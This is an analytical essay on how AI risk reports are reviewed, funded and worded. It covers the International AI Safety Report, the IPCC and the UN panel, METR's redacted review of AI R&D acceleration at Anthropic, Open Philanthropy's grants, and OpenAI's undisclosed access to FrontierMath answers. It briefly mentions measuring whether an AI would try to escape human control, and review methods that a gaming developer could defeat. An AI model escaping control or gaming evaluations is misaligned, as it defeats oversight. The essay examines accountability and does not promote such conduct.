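Although the section is missing, Bengio and the other contributors wrote in the 2025 edition that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". But a dissenter has less to object to in a report that already describes experts as divided. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also write in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the panel gave "technical feedback only", and a nominee who never endorsed the text has little need to disown part of it.

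This makes the review less useful to officials. They can see from a signed note which claim a critic rejects and ask the critic why, but knowing only that experts disagree doesn't help them decide which chapter to doubt.

The United States distanced itself differently. It had a nominee in 2025, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, but Bengio and colleagues don't name it among the countries for 2026, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back that edition. Withdrawing is a stronger gesture than a footnote, but it tells readers less because the government doesn't have to identify which sentences it thinks are wrong.

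### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the project. But the IPCC gives governments much more power than the AI report does. Their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the scientists present to make sure the wording still fits the underlying chapters. Governments accept the long chapters without editing them line by line. The IPCC also publishes the written comments on its drafts and the authors' replies.

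Governments are asked to approve each sentence so that they will find it hard to dismiss later, but this also lets any government hold up a sentence it dislikes. As an invented example, suppose each government has an independent 2% chance of objecting to a sentence. With 30 governments, the sentence would pass unchanged 55% of the time. With the climate panel's 195 members, it would pass unchanged only 2% of the time. In practice, delegates negotiate the wording and usually keep some version of the sentence, but the version they all accept may be vaguer than what the scientists wrote.

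This approval process might suit climate science better than AI. Climate scientists can defend a sentence with decades of measurements, and the panel takes years over each assessment. The AI report has often had only preliminary evidence to draw on. The time horizons in its 2026 edition were out of date within weeks, and a long approval process would have made that worse.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, proposed dividing the work between the United Nations and a separate international body. The United Nations would run a slow, broad process with deep involvement from its member states, like the climate panel's, which could give the findings political legitimacy. The other body would continue to produce yearly assessments of the risks from advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a purely scientist-led process under the United Nations could dilute the content on risk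 and still gain little political legitimacy.

The United Nations has since chosen a fairly similar arrangement. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content of their first report. The report states that it represents their broad consensus, that no member has to endorse every point, and that it doesn't represent the views of the United Nations or any government. Ministers can therefore cite the panel's name to support the report or use the disclaimer to distance themselves from it.

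### Did the reviewers come from a like-minded circle?

An organisation that picks its own critics may pick people who share its assumptions. Some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers already worked in AI safety, including Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Soares, whose employer, MIRI, had received Open Philanthropy grants. One commenter welcomed the superforecasters' reviews as an outside check on what most large effective altruist organisations believed, but acknowledged that some of the superforecasters might belong to the movement too.

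The reviewers disagreed widely in their published reviews, with answers ranging from one in five million to 77%. Thorstad has written at length against the movement's estimates of existential risk. Soares, who was much closer to the funder, gave a probability fifteen times Carlsmith's. The reviewers may still share the belief that the question deserves a long report, since people who think it is not worth taking seriously seldom agree to review 50 pages on it.

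For the international report, the evidence is mainly the names of its reviewers. The roughly 70 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition include Ben Garfinkel and Lifland, two of the twelve public reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and Sevilla and Hobbhahn, two of Epoch AI's founders. Several of the civil society reviewers, such as SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, specialise in risks from advanced AI.

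The same pages also list people with very different views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. They also include the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to bring modest economic gains, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. The panel's members came from governments as different as those of China, Rwanda and Switzerland, and Bengio didn't choose them.

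On this evidence, the charge is only partly right for Carlsmith's reviewers and fairly weak for the international report's. But a list of names is poor evidence either way, because it doesn't show whose comments changed the text. Acemoglu might have persuaded the writers to rewrite the chapter on jobs, or he might have had no effect on it. Carlsmith had far fewer reviewers, but their comments are public, so readers can answer that sort of question.

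### Reviewing evidence that nobody else can see

The public could at least read the documents that all these reviewers commented on, which isn't possible when a company keeps the evidence secret. For example, the best data on how much AI is already speeding up AI research are inside the leading companies.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

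METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. At that share, AI would be adding about 0.8 years of progress, at the old pace, to each year if the pace has doubled, about 0.24 if it is 1.3 times as fast, and 1.6 if it is 3 times as fast.

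Some of the evidence for this is public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

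Most of the other supporting evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say when they depended on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without that analysis, outsiders lack much of what they would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

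A review like this can show that people outside the company examined the evidence and didn't just repeat what the company told them. METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey behind that conclusion was small and badly framed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

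Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company privately put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

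The review doesn't let outsiders check the step from the evidence to the conclusion. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An outsider could replace Cotra's growth rate when it turned out to be wrong, but only METR or Anthropic can notice if METR has misread a redacted chart. The review also can't rule out that Anthropic withheld something. METR said the methods used in an earlier review of Anthropic's work would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

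METR is only partly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But Anthropic chose METR and could decline to invite it back, whereas a government that dislikes the international report can't replace its Chair.

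In September, Cotra (2026) made a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who now works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Financial auditors can work in private because everyone agrees on what correct accounts look like. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends on judgement. Other researchers can't improve that judgement unless they see the evidence. The objection applies fairly directly to METR's assessment, where experts who saw the same data weren't sure what it meant.

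A committee of British MPs has since asked to see the whole report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but regarded this as a trade-off. In a reply of the same title that day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), argued that a reason for keeping material from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

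The MPs would probably need technical help to understand the data, and they couldn't publish what they found. But Anthropic didn't choose them, and they could say whether the hidden evidence seemed to support METR's conclusion.

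## Why the conventions changed: audience, mandate, money or staff

Carlsmith put his own name to a 5% chance of catastrophe and let readers see what his reviewers thought of it. Readers of the AI reports that governments sponsor rarely get either the authors' own probabilities or the reviewers' comments. The obvious explanation is that these reports have a different audience. The argument goes like this:

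1. A funder needs a number to divide its money between causes.
2. Governments need a text that many parties can accept.
3. People find it hard to agree on an author's own probability.
4. So reports for governments leave it out.

Open Philanthropy wanted numbers for comparing AI with malaria, but rough ones were enough. Karnofsky thought any chance between 10% and 50% justified acting. Open Philanthropy also made at least some individual grants without a numerical estimate. In 2017 it gave $2.4 million to Mila, the Montreal AI institute, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) gives only qualitative reasons for the grant. Some of Bengio's plans seemed "quite likely to be valuable", and many talented students passed through his lab. The $1.6 million was what Bengio said he could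 use, $400,000 a year for four years.

The claim that governments need a text everyone can accept fits the climate panel, whose summary they approve line by line, but it fits the *International AI Safety Report* less well because no government can veto a sentence in it. Governments can still withhold their support, as the United States did in 2026, so the writers have some reason to avoid statements that would drive other governments away.

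A report can print several probabilities when people can't agree on one, as Lifland and Jurkovic did when they listed their inputs in separate columns. The disagreement can be wide. Carlsmith's reviewers gave answers from one in five million to 77%. American intelligence agencies did something similar to Lifland and Jurkovic in 2021, in a published summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection, with low confidence. One leaned towards a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others couldn't settle on either. Although the evidence was thin and the subject politically explosive, readers could see how the agencies were divided.

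### Governments publish probabilities when they have data

Central banks publish probabilities too. In 1996 the Bank of England began printing fan charts, which show how likely inflation is to fall within various ranges. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to drop the charts and publish more scenarios. He objected because people learned little from the charts, not because they were hard to agree on.

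Think tanks that write for governments also give numbers, such as Scharre's confidence intervals and RAND's projections in gigawatts. These are a weaker counterexample because they extend measured trends. Neither Scharre nor RAND gave a probability for a disputed claim such as AI escaping human control.

The table compares risks that have a track record with advanced AI, which has none.

| Who produced the document | Risk with a track record | Advanced AI |
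|---|---|---|
| One author | Roodman: 0.70% a decade for a severe solar storm | Carlsmith: 5% by 2070 for a catastrophe |
| One government | UK National Risk Register, 2023: 5–25% over five years for a pandemic | Government Office for Science: no probabilities for its scenarios |
| A body backed by many governments | Climate panel: ranges such as 66–100% for "likely" | *International AI Safety Report*: only other people's probabilities |

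The National Risk Register also covers AI, but as a "chronic" risk with no likelihood attached.

Neither the audience nor the subject alone explains the change, because governments give probabilities for pandemics and the climate but not for AI, while Carlsmith did give one for AI. Six examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that governments and individual authors differ mainly when there is little data.

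One possible reason is that an institution can adopt a probability calculated from many past cases, whatever its staff believe. When there are no past cases, the probability is a personal judgement, so some person or body has to hold it. Open Philanthropy had no institutional view on AI and let Carlsmith speak for himself. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it, so there is nobody to whom the report could attribute a figure like Carlsmith's 5%.

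Davidson's work is a small natural experiment. At Forethought, he and Houlden published their own probabilities for a software intelligence explosion. Davidson was also in the writing group of the 2026 international report, which discusses the same feedback loop without giving the writers' own probability. He may not have worked on that passage, but the report did have a writer who was willing to publish such numbers elsewhere.

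### Was it the mandate, or a different ancestor?

Perhaps forecasting is outside the role of an evidence synthesis. The governments at Bletchley asked for an evidence base, which helps explain why the international report recommends no particular law. Their request explains the missing probabilities less well, because the Chair decides the report's scope. Bengio and colleagues used that freedom to add other people's forecasts to the 2026 edition. They could also have polled the hundred or so experts who contributed and printed the spread of answers. Mandate and audience also partly overlap, since some of the governments that read the report helped set its mandate.

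Official reports may also not descend from Open Philanthropy's reports at all, in which case they never dropped those reports' conventions. The climate panel inspired Bengio's project, and the British scenarios came from a government foresight office. The UK government also paid for the work on the international report. It gave Mila a £200,000 contract for the interim and first full reports, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) followed with a £720,000 contract for the next edition (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025).

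This history explains why the official reports don't state an author's credence, but not why Bengio and colleagues didn't adopt the climate panel's scale of likelihood words, as a report descended from that panel might have been expected to do. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) urged the United Nations' AI panel to use such calibrated language. They complained that its 40 experts had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" when their mandate was to document disagreement as well as agreement.

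The UN panel didn't inherit the climate panel's procedures either. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that an assembly of all member states decides the climate panel's rules on conflicts of interest and preparing reports. The equivalent biodiversity body works the same way. For AI, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, had suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

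The lack of data on advanced AI therefore still seems to be part of the explanation. Bengio and colleagues would have had to guess whether an outcome was "likely", whereas climate scientists can base that judgment on a long series of measurements.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The case that this kind of report came directly from Open Philanthropy is based on money and people. Open Philanthropy made grants to Epoch AI, several Washington think tanks and Bengio's institute. The think-tank figures up to 2023 come from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation published that October.

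| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $1.96 million (2022), $6.9 million (2023), $4.1 million (2025), $8.5 million (2025), $2.7 million (2026), $22.7 million (2026) and three smaller grants |
| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity (2023), $2.5 million (2025) |
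| CNAS | Several, including one for Scharre in 2020 |
| Mila | $2.4 million (2017) and a later $2 million |

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records the first grant to Epoch AI, made two months after its launch. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025 in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), but Epoch AI's *Funders* lists it under April 2024.

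One funder's nine grants to Epoch AI total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations Epoch AI lists with amounts. The others total $2.2 million. These figures leave out small donations, one gift of unstated size and client fees, but Epoch AI would clearly be a much smaller organisation without this funder.

Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $188,558 for "worldview investigations", the name of the team that Carlsmith led. This grant, one of the smaller ones, is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy paid others to do its own kind of work. The other grants are a poor guide to what a report looked like. CSET received $97 million, but its brief on computing power had little in common with Open Philanthropy's reports beyond an explicit model. RAND kept its own system of peer review. The 2017 grant to Mila funded technical safety research and came years before anyone planned an international report.

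### Who moved where

Three of the 24 people in the 2026 report's writing group came from organisations whose work resembles Open Philanthropy's: Davidson and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, and Anson Ho from Epoch AI. Davidson had also worked at Open Philanthropy. Another writer, Charlotte Stix, came from Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn founded after leaving Epoch AI. Sevilla and Lifland were informal reviewers.

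They worked alongside sceptics such as Kapoor, Narayanan and Acemoglu. Davidson and Kapoor would both have had to accept any shared probability for a software intelligence explosion, or the number would have hidden their disagreement.

Bengio and colleagues most clearly inherited the content of the earlier reports. They used Epoch AI's growth rates and cited Davidson's work on the software intelligence explosion, but didn't adopt the conventions of the original reports. It is hard to tell how much their use of this material depended on who the writers were, because anyone writing about trends in computing power would probably have used Epoch AI's database.

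People from this circle also don't all reach the same conclusions. Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Epoch AI, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that aims to help AI automate people's work. Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI, described Mechanize and Apollo Research as based on very different beliefs about how to respond to AI.

### Did one funder shape what governments read?

Politico found that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon fellows worked in federal departments and for three senators leading on AI legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Raji also thought licensing advanced AI would protect the leading companies.

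Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser, who wrote the guide to reasoning transparency, sat on Anthropic's board.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that many of its grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe, and that rules for the most advanced models would cost the richest companies most. Many experts disputed the second point. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. RAND said it had strict rules against funders influencing its analysis, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations.

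These replies mostly answer the charge that a funder dictates conclusions. A funder may have more influence through its choice of whom to pay, which doesn't require telling researchers what to conclude. Before making the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy found "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own. It left him free to choose his projects, but thought it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it found unpromising.

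Some evidence suggests that the grantees' work influenced policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Jason Matheny, RAND's president, said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. The executive action was presumably President Biden's order on AI, which included a compute threshold.

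Part of what Raji feared also happened in the international report, whose 2026 edition dropped its sections on bias, privacy and copyright. But Bengio and colleagues had other reasons, including the new UN panel, and nothing in the record connects the decision to a grant. Epoch AI's figures are easier to check than most research that depends on one donor, because anyone can download the data. The critics have a better case that funders influence which questions get studied, since a funder that worried most about bias might have paid for an equally careful database of discrimination complaints.

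*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) treats people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as one "epistemic community" with its own ways of producing knowledge, including AI forecasting. Because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep entering public debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the 2024 study's concerns about intellectual monoculture and a small group's outsized influence on policy. It proposes requiring documentation that lets outsiders challenge the group's claims.

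Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed the focus on AI catastrophe as "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely these claims were to come true and how certain anyone was. Carlsmith had answered both questions for Open Philanthropy two years earlier, in a form that let critics attack each premise. Someone who suspects that a funder's outlook has shaped the international report has much less to examine, because its writers don't give their own probabilities and the reviewers' comments aren't public.

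The criticism returned in September 2026. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues had already objected that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, but they stressed that this wasn't evidence of capture.

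The British record has similar gaps. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the government assessed conflicts of interest before giving Mila the £720,000 contract. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required it only to confirm that the assessment had taken place.

### Epoch AI's clients and FrontierMath

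Epoch AI also earns money from organisations with an interest in its findings. Its clients include DSIT and the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU AI Act. They also include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose models the Act covers. Epoch AI prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests some of its funds in shares in chip and AI companies.

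Some of the advice is private, so officials could ask Epoch AI how likely something is without any minister having to defend the answer in public. There is no public record of whether they do.

Epoch AI's most serious disclosure failure came in November 2024, when it announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI marketed o3 using its FrontierMath score of about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%.

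The contract didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but Sevilla later admitted that it had told only those who asked. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which said that more than 60 contributors didn't know about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. The post also raised the question of whether OpenAI could see the problems and answers.

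Epoch AI then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of them, and said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, to test models independently. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Sevilla added that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access.

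FrontierMath did not affect the computing figures that governments borrow, which readers can check against public data. Readers couldn't check FrontierMath in the same way because its problems had to stay secret to be useful as a test. Until Epoch AI explained the arrangement, they had no reliable way to know that the company with the record score also had most of the answers.
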